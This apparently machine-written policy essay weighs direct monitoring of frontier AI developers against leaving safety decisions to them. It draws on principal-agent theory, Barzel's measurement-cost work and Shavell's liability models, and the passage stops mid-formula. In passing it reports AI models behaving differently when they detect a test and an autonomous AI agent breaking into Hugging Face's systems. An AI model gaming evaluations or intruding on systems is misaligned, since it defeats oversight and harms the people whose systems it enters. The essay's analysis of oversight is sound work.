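# How regulators choose between monitoring AI developers directly and leaving safety decisions to them

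## Why a developer's safety effort is hard for a regulator to see

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. These systems write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. But criminals can use them to break into networks or get help making weapons, and the systems sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The amount of harm depends partly on how much care the developer takes. That care requires staff, computing power and time that the company could otherwise use to improve its next model or release it sooner. "Safety effort" means all the resources a developer devotes to preventing harm, as distinct from how safe its systems turn out to be.

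A government that wants more safety effort has two broad options. Under direct monitoring, the regulator, or someone it appoints and controls, observes the developer's safety work or tests its systems. Under delegated autonomy, the developer decides how to achieve safety, within limits that the regulator sets. Which works better depends largely on what the regulator can see, and it sees fairly little of what AI developers do.

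### The regulator as principal, the developer as agent

A regulator and a frontier AI developer are in what economists call a principal-agent relation. The principal, here a regulator acting for the public, wants something done. The agent, here the developer, does it, knows more than the principal about how the work is going, and has aims of its own. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) treats the regulation of automated decisions this way, with a firm that wants profit and a regulator that also cares about matters such as fairness, safety and financial stability. Unlike an employer, a regulator does not pay its agent, so it has to work mostly through permissions, demands for information and penalties.

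The aims diverge because of an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients lose, and they were neither the developer nor its customer. Moral hazard makes this worse. It is the temptation to take less care when others cannot see the care taken and bear part of the loss. (Hidden care differs from a hidden type: a regulator may also not know whether it is dealing with a competent company in the first place.)

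*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises the standard model, by the economist Bengt Holmström. He designed it for teams, but the reasoning also applies to AI developers. Let Y(e) be the total benefit of effort e, and c(e) its cost. For everyone taken together, effort should rise until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, so that Y′(e) = c′(e). An agent who receives only a share α of the benefit stops where αY′(e) = c′(e), which is too early if returns are diminishing.

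Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and $50 million a year of extra safety work would cut its yearly probability from 3% to 1%. The work would prevent $200 million a year in expected damage, four times its cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its own expected saving would be $20 million a year, so skipping the work would be more profitable. A regulator who could see the work and knew its value would require it.

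Customers close part of this gap. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build on an AI model and bear costs when it misbehaves. These firms will pay more for a safer model, so the provider profits from supplying one. In this setting, competition among the firms generally raises safety investment. Audits and fines raise it further, but they lower profits and may slow adoption. The developer's α is therefore not zero. But customers pay to avoid their own losses, not those of the hospital's patients, and they can only pay for safety they can recognise.

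### What an outsider can observe, and what a developer can stage

A regulator can look at two kinds of evidence. Input measures record what the developer did, such as hours of testing or the number of people guarding its systems. Output measures record what resulted, such as accidents, break-ins or injuries. Testing a finished model before release falls somewhere between the two, since it examines a product of the developer's work but not its effects in the world.

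Developers document testing before release more than any other safety work. They usually publish a system card, a report on a new model and the tests they ran on it, which takes almost no effort to read. But omissions from the card are hard to interpret. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the card mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or withheld the results. More detailed reports also leave things out. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of seven experts grade nine AI companies, includes a survey that asks whether the released model was the same version that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind answered that it had made very minor changes to Gemini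 3.1 Pro between those tests and release, and that the summary card had not mentioned them. The changes may well have been harmless, but a regulator reading the card could not have known about them.

An outsider who runs independent tests needs specialists and access, and the developer still decides what to disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call one result of this "portfolio blindness". A company keeps many versions of its models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly conclude that the flagship model is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which is a problem for AI evaluations generally.

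Outsiders also see less of the security that matters most. Anyone can probe a public product, though doing it well takes skill. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two new flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent. They first thought the flaws useless to an attacker, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. But outsiders cannot test on their own how well a developer protects its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and that a thief would want to copy. The Future of Life Institute did not grade spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose it. A developer can therefore show a visitor a well-defended product while leaving its training systems unprotected, which Brundage and colleagues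 list among the ways an audit can mislead. Outsiders can test some internal systems if the developer agrees. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with Anthropic's agreement, a skilled staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

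Internal use is probably the hardest part to see. Developers use their strongest models in-house, often with fewer safeguards, to write code and do research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that this use doesn't prompt the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny by researchers and competitors that follow a public release. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that what seemed to be an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had full access to its own records but could not tell which model was behind the agent. *The Courtesy Regime*, by harmoniousdiscourse, recounts that it learned the answer five days later, when OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own.

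Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could report which tasks their models do internally, how long the models run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Reporting this is easier than hosting outside assessors, but it can reveal research strategy to competitors, and it remains the developer's own account. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to take in assessors from four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, committed six people for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be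 enough* (2026) objected that assessors could talk freely only to pre-approved staff and could not read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected the arrangement to deepen. Assessors on these terms learn far more than readers of system cards do, but the company influences which staff they can talk to.

Outsiders have to guess how many people a developer has working on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, had to work from a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job advertisements at two developers, which is easy to follow but shows whom a company wants to hire, not what they do after they arrive. *How much of AI labs research is safety* describes an attempt to classify companies' publications from their titles using a language model, and warns that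 differences between companies partly reflect what each chooses to post and where. Asking developers directly does not help much either. When the Future of Life Institute requested the number of technical staff on safety teams, the Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no figures. A headcount is also easy to inflate, because the company decides which jobs count as safety jobs.

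The last of the five signs, willingness to delay a launch, is arguably the most telling, because a delay costs the company money. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An outsider can see that a model is late but cannot easily tell whether the cause is safety, software faults or a shortage of computing power, and the company can give the more flattering reason. Outsiders also do not see when a company should have postponed a launch but did not. Promises to pause are weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near a danger threshold.

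A better clue to a developer's safety effort is how long it is willing to wait for outside tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, evaluators often need 20 or more business days.

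Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels. The first takes a few weeks to a few months and concentrates on one system. The second takes months at least and adds internal documents and interviews with staff across the company. The third takes several years and gives auditors full access to the models' internals. The fourth is continuous verification meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. That leaves regulators with the lower two, which can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud and are the most vulnerable to a company staging what auditors see.

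### Why a clean record proves little

When effort is hard to see, a regulator can judge developers by results instead, but this works only if harms are frequent enough to count. A city can judge a bus company by its collisions, for example. The harms that worry AI regulators most are severe and rare, so the absence of such harm is weak evidence of a developer's safety effort.

A careful developer might have a 1% chance of a major accident each year, and a careless one a 3% chance. If these risks stay constant and each year is independent of the last, the careful developer has about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of going five years without an accident, and the careless one has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵). Both will most likely have a clean record after five years, even though the careless developer's annual risk is three times as high.

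Suppose a regulator faces one of the two developers and does not know which, with even odds on each. Five years without an accident should raise its confidence that this is the careful one from 50% to about 53%. Reaching 95% would take about 144 years without an accident. An accident is stronger evidence. If the developer has at least one in the five years, the probability that it is the careless one rises to about 74%, so a regulator that punishes on that evidence would punish the careful developer about one time in four. Penalties based on outcomes can therefore punish bad luck rather than bad decisions. Gillis and colleagues make the same complaint about judging a lender by its defaults, which depend on who applies and on the state of the economy as well as on the lending model.

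The rates are invented, and real developers are harder to judge than these two. They replace their models every few months, so a five-year record would mix many different systems. Smaller incidents happen more often and could give the regulator more evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. Eighty incidents are enough to learn something from, but the regulator mostly depends on the company to notice and record what happens inside it. A developer that looks harder will find more incidents, so penalising developers for the number they record gives them a reason to stop looking.

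### From inspectors on site to liability after harm

Regulators can monitor developers more or less closely. The closest arrangement puts inspectors on site. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors with live access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must hand over trial plans and results before and during testing. In a less close arrangement, government specialists test the product but don't monitor the developer's daily work. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, do this under voluntary agreements.

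The government can also have a third party inspect developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes and criticises proposals in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that compete to certify developers. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditing under public oversight because, they argue, governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace with the technology.

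An even more hands-off approach is to require a plan but let the developer write it. Scholars call this management-based regulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit Californian and EU law, is a plan of this kind. The most hands-off approach is liability, under which the developer makes all the decisions itself and pays if a court later finds it responsible for harm. Liability spares the regulator the cost of monitoring, but it applies only after the harm has occurred, and a court can't collect more than the company and its insurers have.

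Real regimes combine monitoring and delegation. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a trade in which developers who opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies gain protection from liability when customers misuse their models. OpenAI's position in November 2026 was also mixed. It had published its plan and let government specialists test its products, and within a single week California sued it and it signed up its four outside assessors. A regulator therefore has to choose between monitoring and delegating for each decision, rather than for a company as a whole. It might inspect the protection of model weights closely, require a written plan for internal use, and leave the choice of training methods entirely to the developer.

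## Measurement-cost theory and the case for leaving decisions to the developer

Employers face a choice similar to the regulator's. They can watch a worker closely and pay by the hour, or pay by results and leave the worker alone. Between 1972 and 1987, a few economists worked out when each arrangement makes sense. Their answer depends mainly on measurement cost, which is the cost of finding out how much of a valued attribute, such as care, is present, including the cost of errors. They wrote about firms, farms and shops, so their theory needs some adapting before it applies to AI.

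### Who should watch a team

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz start with an example of joint work, in which two people lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can see how much they load in a day, but the total doesn't show how hard each person lifted. If they split the pay equally, a loader who slacks gets all the benefit of the easier work but bears only half of the loss in output, so both have a reason to slack.

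Alchian and Demsetz propose that someone specialise in watching the team. The watcher could slack too, so they make the watcher the residual claimant, who keeps the gains and bears the losses left over after everyone else is paid. Careless watching then costs the watcher money. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, agree that monitoring is important but find the emphasis on teams too narrow, because the same problem arises in a firm's dealings with suppliers, customers and lenders, whether or not they work jointly.

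Alchian and Demsetz's solution fits a government inspector badly. The inspector earns the same salary whether a model turns out safe or not, so the motive to inspect carefully has to come from elsewhere, such as professional standards or supervision by a legislature.

### Why the seller sorts the oranges

Yoram Barzel, an economist at the University of Washington, asked who should do the measuring when both sides of a trade could. The main example in his *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982) is a shopper who buys oranges for their juice. The shop sells them by weight, and the skin hides how much juice each one holds.

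Suppose the grocer puts mixed oranges in one bin at a single price per pound. A shopper who wants only the juiciest quarter has to examine about four oranges for each one bought, or about three if the top third will do. The more the oranges vary, the more a shopper gains by picking through them, because the shopper can keep the very good ones and put the very bad ones back.

But picking through oranges doesn't produce any more juice. Suppose examining an orange takes a cent's worth of time, and an orange from the top quarter is worth 6 cents more than the average one. A shopper examines four oranges on average to find one, spending 4 cents to gain 6. The 6 cents come from the grocer and from later shoppers, who find worse oranges at the same price, so the 4 cents are wasted for the group as a whole. Some picking is useful when shoppers have different tastes, since it matches oranges to the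 people who like them most. Even then, Barzel argues, buyers pick too much, because each continues until an extra dollar of effort brings in only a dollar of value, even if that dollar comes from someone else.

If the grocer sorts instead, also at a cent per orange, he examines each orange once and makes each bin just uniform enough that nobody gains by picking through it. When shoppers sort, they examine every orange at least once and some several times, because each new shopper goes through what the last one rejected. Shoppers care about the price plus their own trouble, so a grocer who sorts can make the better offer, and competition forces other grocers to do the same. The seller therefore measures even when he is no better at it than the buyer. If picking becomes harder for shoppers, the grocer can sort less finely, and the total cost to the shopper falls. This works only while shoppers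 can judge a grocer's fruit as a whole. If they can't, a grocer can overcharge them, and they have to rely on reputation.

The same reasoning favours one good set of tests by an AI developer over separate tests by every customer and government, provided that outsiders can trust the results. That is a major condition. Competition disciplines grocers because their customers can shop elsewhere, but most people whom a dangerous model could harm are not the developer's customers.

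### What can replace inspection

Barzel explains several ordinary contracts as ways to avoid inspecting goods before a sale. A warranty leaves the measuring to the buyer, who discovers a new car's defects by driving it. Without one, buyers would examine several cars to find the best. But an owner with a warranty may treat the car carelessly, so sellers offer warranties mostly where they can cheaply check a complaint, as with new cars but not used ones.

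With a share contract, nobody has to estimate a product's value in advance. Nobody knows how well a novel will sell, for example. If publishers bid fixed sums for it, each would have to pay for market research, even though its popularity will soon be clear from sales. A royalty makes most of that research unnecessary, but the publisher will advertise less because the author takes part of the extra revenue. A brand name gives the seller a reason to maintain quality, because one bad tin of peas reduces sales of every other tin under the same label. The loss is greater when shoppers expect to meet the brand often.

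All of these arrangements take effect after the sale, so they suit harms that show up soon, fall on the customer and leave the seller in business. A company whose AI coding assistant keeps failing can demand a refund or switch to a competitor. If a criminal uses AI to attack a hospital, the patients have neither option because they aren't the developer's customers. After a large enough catastrophe, the developer may make no further sales, so customers couldn't penalize it by leaving.

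When the quality buyers care about is too expensive to measure, they often use a proxy, a visible trait correlated with it. Red apples tend to taste better, so shoppers pay more for redness. If a fertiliser makes apples redder without improving their taste, growers will use it, and one who doesn't will lose money unless he can convince shoppers that his duller apples taste as good. Redness then becomes a poorer guide to taste. It remains of some use because growers stop adding fertiliser at some point, as each extra dose reddens the apples less and shoppers pay less for the extra colour.

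Producers also change whatever the measure leaves out. *Yoram Barzel*, a memoir by his former student and co-author Allen (2024), describes a tax on each dozen eggs that ignores their size, which leads farmers to keep hens that lay bigger eggs. Barzel's example is the futures market, where traders buy crops by written specification without knowing the seller. The crops meet every specification, yet people in the trade describe them as low-quality or "garbage" grade. Barzel suggests that growers have no reason to supply good qualities that the specification omits. By analogy, a developer judged on a fixed list of safety tests would prepare for those tests and neglect dangers they don't cover.

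When a finished product is hard to judge, a buyer can watch the work instead. Barzel notes that airlines employ engineers to inspect their planes while Boeing is building them. The outside assessors OpenAI agreed to take in are doing something similar. This part of the theory therefore supports monitoring a developer's work directly, if that costs less than judging the finished model. Barzel says his examples illustrate the theory and should not count as a test of it.

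### Why the hardest party to watch should bear the result

The strongest argument for delegated autonomy comes from a later article, Barzel's *The Entrepreneur's Reward for Self-Policing* (1987). Barzel imagines two people who want to work together. One makes a product by routine methods, and a small sample of the work shows how hard that person is trying. The other buys materials, finds premises, arranges credit and sells the product. The second person's results depend partly on luck, such as whether bargains turn up, so a bad year might be due to bad luck rather than poor effort.

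A business expert and a maker could trade as independent firms, but the expert could then overcharge for materials or underpay for the product. They could share the proceeds, but the expert could slack and blame bad luck. If the expert instead hires the maker at a fixed wage and keeps what is left, both problems largely disappear, because the maker's effort is easy to check and any slacking by the expert reduces the expert's own income. Barzel hypothesizes that the person whose contribution is hardest to measure tends to become the residual claimant. Alchian and Demsetz hold that the boss keeps the residual as a reason to monitor others, whereas Barzel holds that the boss keeps it because others can't monitor the boss, and supervises them as a result.

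Much safety work at an AI developer resembles the expert's job. Staff decide which odd results to investigate, how long to look for behaviour that nobody predicted, and when a safeguard is good enough. An inspector can count the hours but will struggle to tell good judgement from bad, and a year without incidents could be luck. If the developer bore the full consequences of these decisions, it would lose money by being careless even if nobody could prove it had been, so the regulator wouldn't need to separate luck from care.

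Barzel adds that the employer usually has to put in capital. Workers on fixed wages worry that the employer will stop paying when business is bad, so the employer's own money serves as a bond, which the employer loses by breaking the promise to pay. The 1987 model covers only small firms whose owner also takes part in production. Barzel proposes ways to test it. For example, when a truck driver and a bulldozer operator dig ditches together, the driver should more often be the employer as drivers' market wages rise. Barzel doesn't carry out any such test in the article, so its main claim is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established result.

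### Adding up the costs of each arrangement

A regulator can compare arrangements by their agency costs, which Jensen and Meckling define as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding, and the residual loss. Bonding covers whatever the agent does to guarantee good behaviour, such as paying for an audit. The residual loss is the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. Jensen and Meckling warn against calling an arrangement wasteful merely because these costs are above zero. It is more useful to compare it with another arrangement that people could actually adopt.

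*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the sum to a person who delegates tasks to an AI agent. If the person gives the agent wider powers, there is less to review but more can go wrong. Neither work extends the sum to a regulator and an AI developer, but the extension is fairly direct. The regulator should monitor where measurement costs little compared with the loss it prevents, and leave decisions to the developer where measurement is expensive and the developer bears the consequences.

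The developer in the earlier example faces a 3% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident and can cut it to 1% with $50 million of safety work. Suppose the first $20 million, spent on routine tests, cuts the chance to 2%, and the other $30 million, spent on open-ended investigation, cuts it to 1%. Each part prevents $100 million a year in expected damage. A developer that bears a tenth of the damage saves only $10 million from either part, so it would do neither.

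Under delegated autonomy, the law requires a written safety plan and an outside audit, which together cost $10 million. The plan and audit ensure that the developer does the routine tests but not the investigation, which is too hard to document. The residual loss is the $100 million of damage that the investigation would have prevented, minus its $30 million cost. Under direct monitoring, inspectors ensure that the developer does both the tests and the investigation, but they also order $5 million of useless work, and their measurement costs an amount M.

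| Yearly cost, $ million | Autonomy, developer bears 10% of damage | Autonomy, developer bears 50% | Direct monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's measurement | 0 | 0 | M |
| Plan and audit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Residual loss | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 10 | M + 5 |

With the first developer, direct monitoring is cheaper as long as M is below $75 million. A developer that bears half the damage would save itself $50 million by spending $30 million on the investigation, so it investigates unasked, and direct monitoring is cheaper only if M is below $5 million. Inspection that costs $40 million a year is therefore worthwhile only with the first developer. A developer has reason to investigate unasked once its share of the damage reaches 30%, because the investigation then saves it as much as it costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a similar limit for checking the output of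 AI systems. A task is economically unverifiable when checking it costs more than the verification budget, which is the most that anyone will pay to have it checked. In the example, the regulator's verification budget is $75 million for the first developer and $5 million for the second, although the work is identical.

The measurement cost, M, also depends on who does the measuring. Jensen and Meckling note that a manager already collects much of the information that investors want, so it can be cheapest for the manager to write the accounts and pay an outsider to verify them. An AI developer has a similar advantage, since its staff keep records of training and testing for their own use. The outsider who verifies those records may need supervision too. Brundage and colleagues warn that, without public oversight, private audits could turn into "compliance theater".

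Direct monitoring can also make developers too cautious. Jensen and Meckling describe lenders who gain so much control over a firm that they force it into overly safe projects and reduce its total value. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products might do the same to a developer. The $5 million of useless work would then be far too low a figure.

### When outsiders bear the loss

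In Jensen and Meckling's account, the agent pays for its own bad incentives. An owner who sells part of a firm has less reason to run it well. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, which gives the owner a reason to accept monitoring or offer guarantees. People whom an AI catastrophe would harm have not bought anything from the developer, so they cannot respond by paying less. Barzel's argument needs a similar condition. He writes in a note at the end of the 1987 article that property rights are well defined only if the party that can affect an outcome also bears its effect. A frontier developer can affect the odds of a catastrophe but would bear only a small part of the harm.

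Both articles show what happens when this condition fails. Barzel notes that a lender can lose the whole loan if a project fails but gains nothing extra if it succeeds, so the borrower has a reason to choose riskier projects even when their expected return is lower. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money, and say that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000. The public is in a worse position than the lender because it earns no interest and never agreed to take the risk.

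Larger accidents make the problem worse. Suppose the developer in the example has only $1 billion to lose, and the accident would do $100 billion of damage instead of $10 billion. Its share of the damage falls to 1%. The residual loss from skipping the investigation is then $970 million a year, and direct monitoring is worth up to $975 million. Even if inspectors could secure the investigation only half the time, monitoring would be worth up to $490 million. High measurement costs are therefore a weak argument for autonomy when the possible harm is very large and falls mostly on others.

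When a developer's safety decisions impose costs on other people, bargaining could in principle solve the problem. Barzel and Allen, in *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* (2023), give the example of Robinson Crusoe, who gathers coconuts while Friday bears the cost. On his own, Crusoe gathers 100, but 60 would be best for the two combined, so Friday pays him to stop at 60. This works because the island has only two people and bargaining costs nothing. Millions of potential victims can't negotiate with a developer over its safety budget, which is a reason to have a regulator act for them.

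The developer's own staff and owners would suffer in a catastrophe too, but this makes the developer careful only if being careful would let it avoid the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this condition may fail. It models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most things that people can. Let V be the value of the system, π the chance that it is safe, S the follower's share of the value, I the leader's cost and D the damage that each suffers if it is unsafe. The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. Both expect the same damage, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. The leader goes ahead once V exceeds I/[π(1 − 2S)], however large D is.

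The paper's remedy is close to Barzel's bond. Each developer posts capital and forfeits it if it deploys a system without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows. With a deposit K, the threshold for V rises to [I + (1 − π)K]/[π(1 − 2S)]. If π is 0.9, S is 0.2 and I is $10 billion, a deposit of $100 billion raises the threshold from about $18.5 billion to about $37 billion. The formula multiplies the deposit by the chance that the system is unsafe, so a forfeit that applied to every uncertified deployment would deter more. Measurement is still necessary under this remedy, because the certifier has to judge whether the system is safe.

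Liability has the same weakness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety practices makes it hard to establish responsibility after harm as well as to verify claims before it. A court judging whether a developer took care faces much the same measurement problem as an inspector, so the paper proposes that developers document their safety work. An insurer that covers the damage would have its own money at stake, so it fits the role of Alchian and Demsetz's watcher better than a salaried inspector does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrow and demanding insurance requirement for frontier AI over a broad and permissive one. According to the paper, how well insurers reduce risk depends partly on the size, frequency and novelty of losses. AI catastrophes look difficult for insurers on all three.

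Several parts of the theory hold regardless of who bears the harm. The developer is still probably the cheapest source of records about its own work, although the law now has to require the outside check that investors would have obtained by paying less without it. Proxies can still be gamed. The case for autonomy is still good where the developer bears most of the loss, as with service failures that drive customers away. Protection of model weights is a mixed case, because a developer will spend money to keep its trade secrets from competitors, but not the additional amount that would be worth spending to protect the public from anyone who steals the weights.

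When safety work mainly protects outsiders, the difficulty of measuring it does not justify leaving it to the developer. A regulator can try to make the work easier to measure, for instance by requiring developers to keep records that an inspector can use. It can also penalize something easy to observe, such as releasing a model without a certificate. If neither is good enough and the possible harm is very large, the remaining option is to restrict the activity itself.

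## Models of inspection, incentives and delegated authority

A penalty makes a developer careful only if the developer expects to lose more by being careless than by taking precautions. Economists have modelled when this holds, mostly for restaurants, teachers and company managers. Several of their models also apply to AI developers, but each depends on assumptions that a regulator would need to check.

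### How often an inspector has to come

Let c be the yearly cost of a piece of safety work and F the penalty for skipping it. Let i be the chance that an inspector comes in a given year, and d the chance that an inspector who comes notices that the work is missing. A developer that cares only about its average costs will do the work if

i × d × F ≥ c.

Suppose c is $50 million, as in the earlier examples. If F is $1 million, a plausible fixed cap in a statute, the developer would save $49 million by skipping the work and paying the fine, even if an inspector came every year and never missed anything. Inspection would deter it only if bad publicity cost it another $49 million. If F is $1.5 billion, which is 3% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, i × d needs to be only about 3.3%. That means one inspection every 30 years if the inspector always notices missing work, or one every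 three years if the inspector notices it a tenth of the time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates how likely an auditor is to find a given fault when checking 8 of a company's 20 controls, assuming the auditor notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. At a 32% chance of detection, the expected fine is $480 million if the full fine is $1.5 billion, and $320,000 if it is $1 million. The book recommends improving detection and choosing better which controls to check, rather than adding auditors. An 80% detection rate may be realistic for a control such as an access log, but it would be optimistic for an open-ended search for dangers that nobody predicted.

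The analysis so far assumes a fixed inspection rate. If inspectors decide when to look, a larger fine may not increase compliance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models that check other models' work, describes a "paradox of penalties" in which a larger penalty leads inspectors to look less often, while compliance depends only on the inspectors' own costs and rewards.

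Suppose an inspection costs the agency $2 million, catching a lapse is worth $20 million to it, and inspectors never miss a lapse. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a lapse is at least 10%. If developers skipped safety work less often than that, inspectors would stop coming and developers would start skipping it again. If they skipped it more often, inspectors would always come, and the fine would outweigh what developers saved by skipping it. In equilibrium, developers skip the work 10% of the time. Doubling the fine from $1.5 billion to $3 billion lowers the inspection rate from 3.3% to 1.7% but doesn't change how often developers skip the work.

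A regulator can avoid the paradox by committing to an inspection rate in advance, for example in law. The paper also notes that researchers have disputed whether the paradox holds when the two sides interact repeatedly, as an AI regulator and a few developers would.

Two models of AI regulation describe what a rule would do if everyone obeyed it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* lists as a limitation its assumption of perfect enforcement through large enough fines. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak minimum standard for the firms that adapt a general-purpose model can make the final product less safe, but it too assumes strict penalties for anyone who breaks the rule.

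### Checking only after harm

Most inspections only confirm that a firm is already taking precautions. Courts can be much cheaper because they examine a firm's precautions only after harm occurs. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2012) gives the example of restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000. Sprinklers cut the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500.

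With a $100,000 fine, an inspector has to check at least 2% of restaurants for the expected fine to match the $2,000 price of sprinklers. These inspections cost $10 per restaurant. Under a negligence rule, a restaurant without sprinklers has a 4% chance of a fire and a $100,000 bill. It installs sprinklers because they cost less than the $4,000 it would otherwise pay on average. Only 1% of restaurants then have fires, and the courts spend $5 per restaurant. The negligence rule costs less to enforce because skipping sprinklers makes a court case more likely but doesn't affect the chance of a random inspection.

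The example assumes that the restaurant can pay. The earlier developer, with $1 billion to lose and a 3% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident, could not pay for the harm. Negligence costs it only $30 million a year on average, so skipping the $50 million of safety work is still profitable. An inspector who could impose a fine of the same $1 billion would need only a 5% chance of catching the lapse to offset the $50 million saved. The fine is a stronger deterrent because it can be imposed without an accident, which will probably never happen. Shavell likewise finds that regulation can do better than negligence suits when a firm's assets are far enough below the harm.

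Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets out the general case. A firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the firm's assets. For society as a whole, the best choice minimises x + p(x) × h. The firm therefore takes too little care whenever some victims don't sue or the harm exceeds its assets. The regulator has a different handicap. It knows how much harm firms could do on average but not how much each one could do, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

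In Shavell's numerical example, firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires each to spend about $86 on care. Liability alone works better than that standard if firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, but worse if firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time. In the first case, combining liability with a lower standard of $70 works better still, because the threat of a lawsuit makes most firms spend more than the minimum. Shavell later argued that meeting a standard should not protect a firm from negligence claims, since courts can examine its conduct in more detail than regulators can. Ball's proposed trade, in which certified developers gain protection when customers misuse their models, conflicts with that advice.

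Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between liability and regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the developer's superior knowledge and the lower cost of acting only after harm favour liability. The risks that a developer couldn't pay or would escape a lawsuit favour regulation, at least for catastrophes. Hugging Face learned whose agent had broken into its systems only when OpenAI disclosed that it was its own. If a company didn't disclose this, the victim might not know whom to sue. Mandatory insurance could increase what victims collect, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that the scope of liability limits how much insurers can regulate.

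The regulator may also understand a danger better than developers do. In an extension of the 1983 model, firms that underestimate a danger take too little care even under full liability, and a better-informed regulator can correct them. A government might, for example, have better intelligence than developers about who is trying to steal model weights.

### When the regulator can measure only part of the work

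The inspection condition treats safety work as one job that a developer either does or skips. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study agents who have several jobs, only some of which the principal can measure. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, raised scores by giving students answers to a statewide test.

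In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The agent will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, but needs a reward to do more. If the measure is perfectly accurate, the best reward for each unit of measured effort is

r = B₁ − k × B₂,

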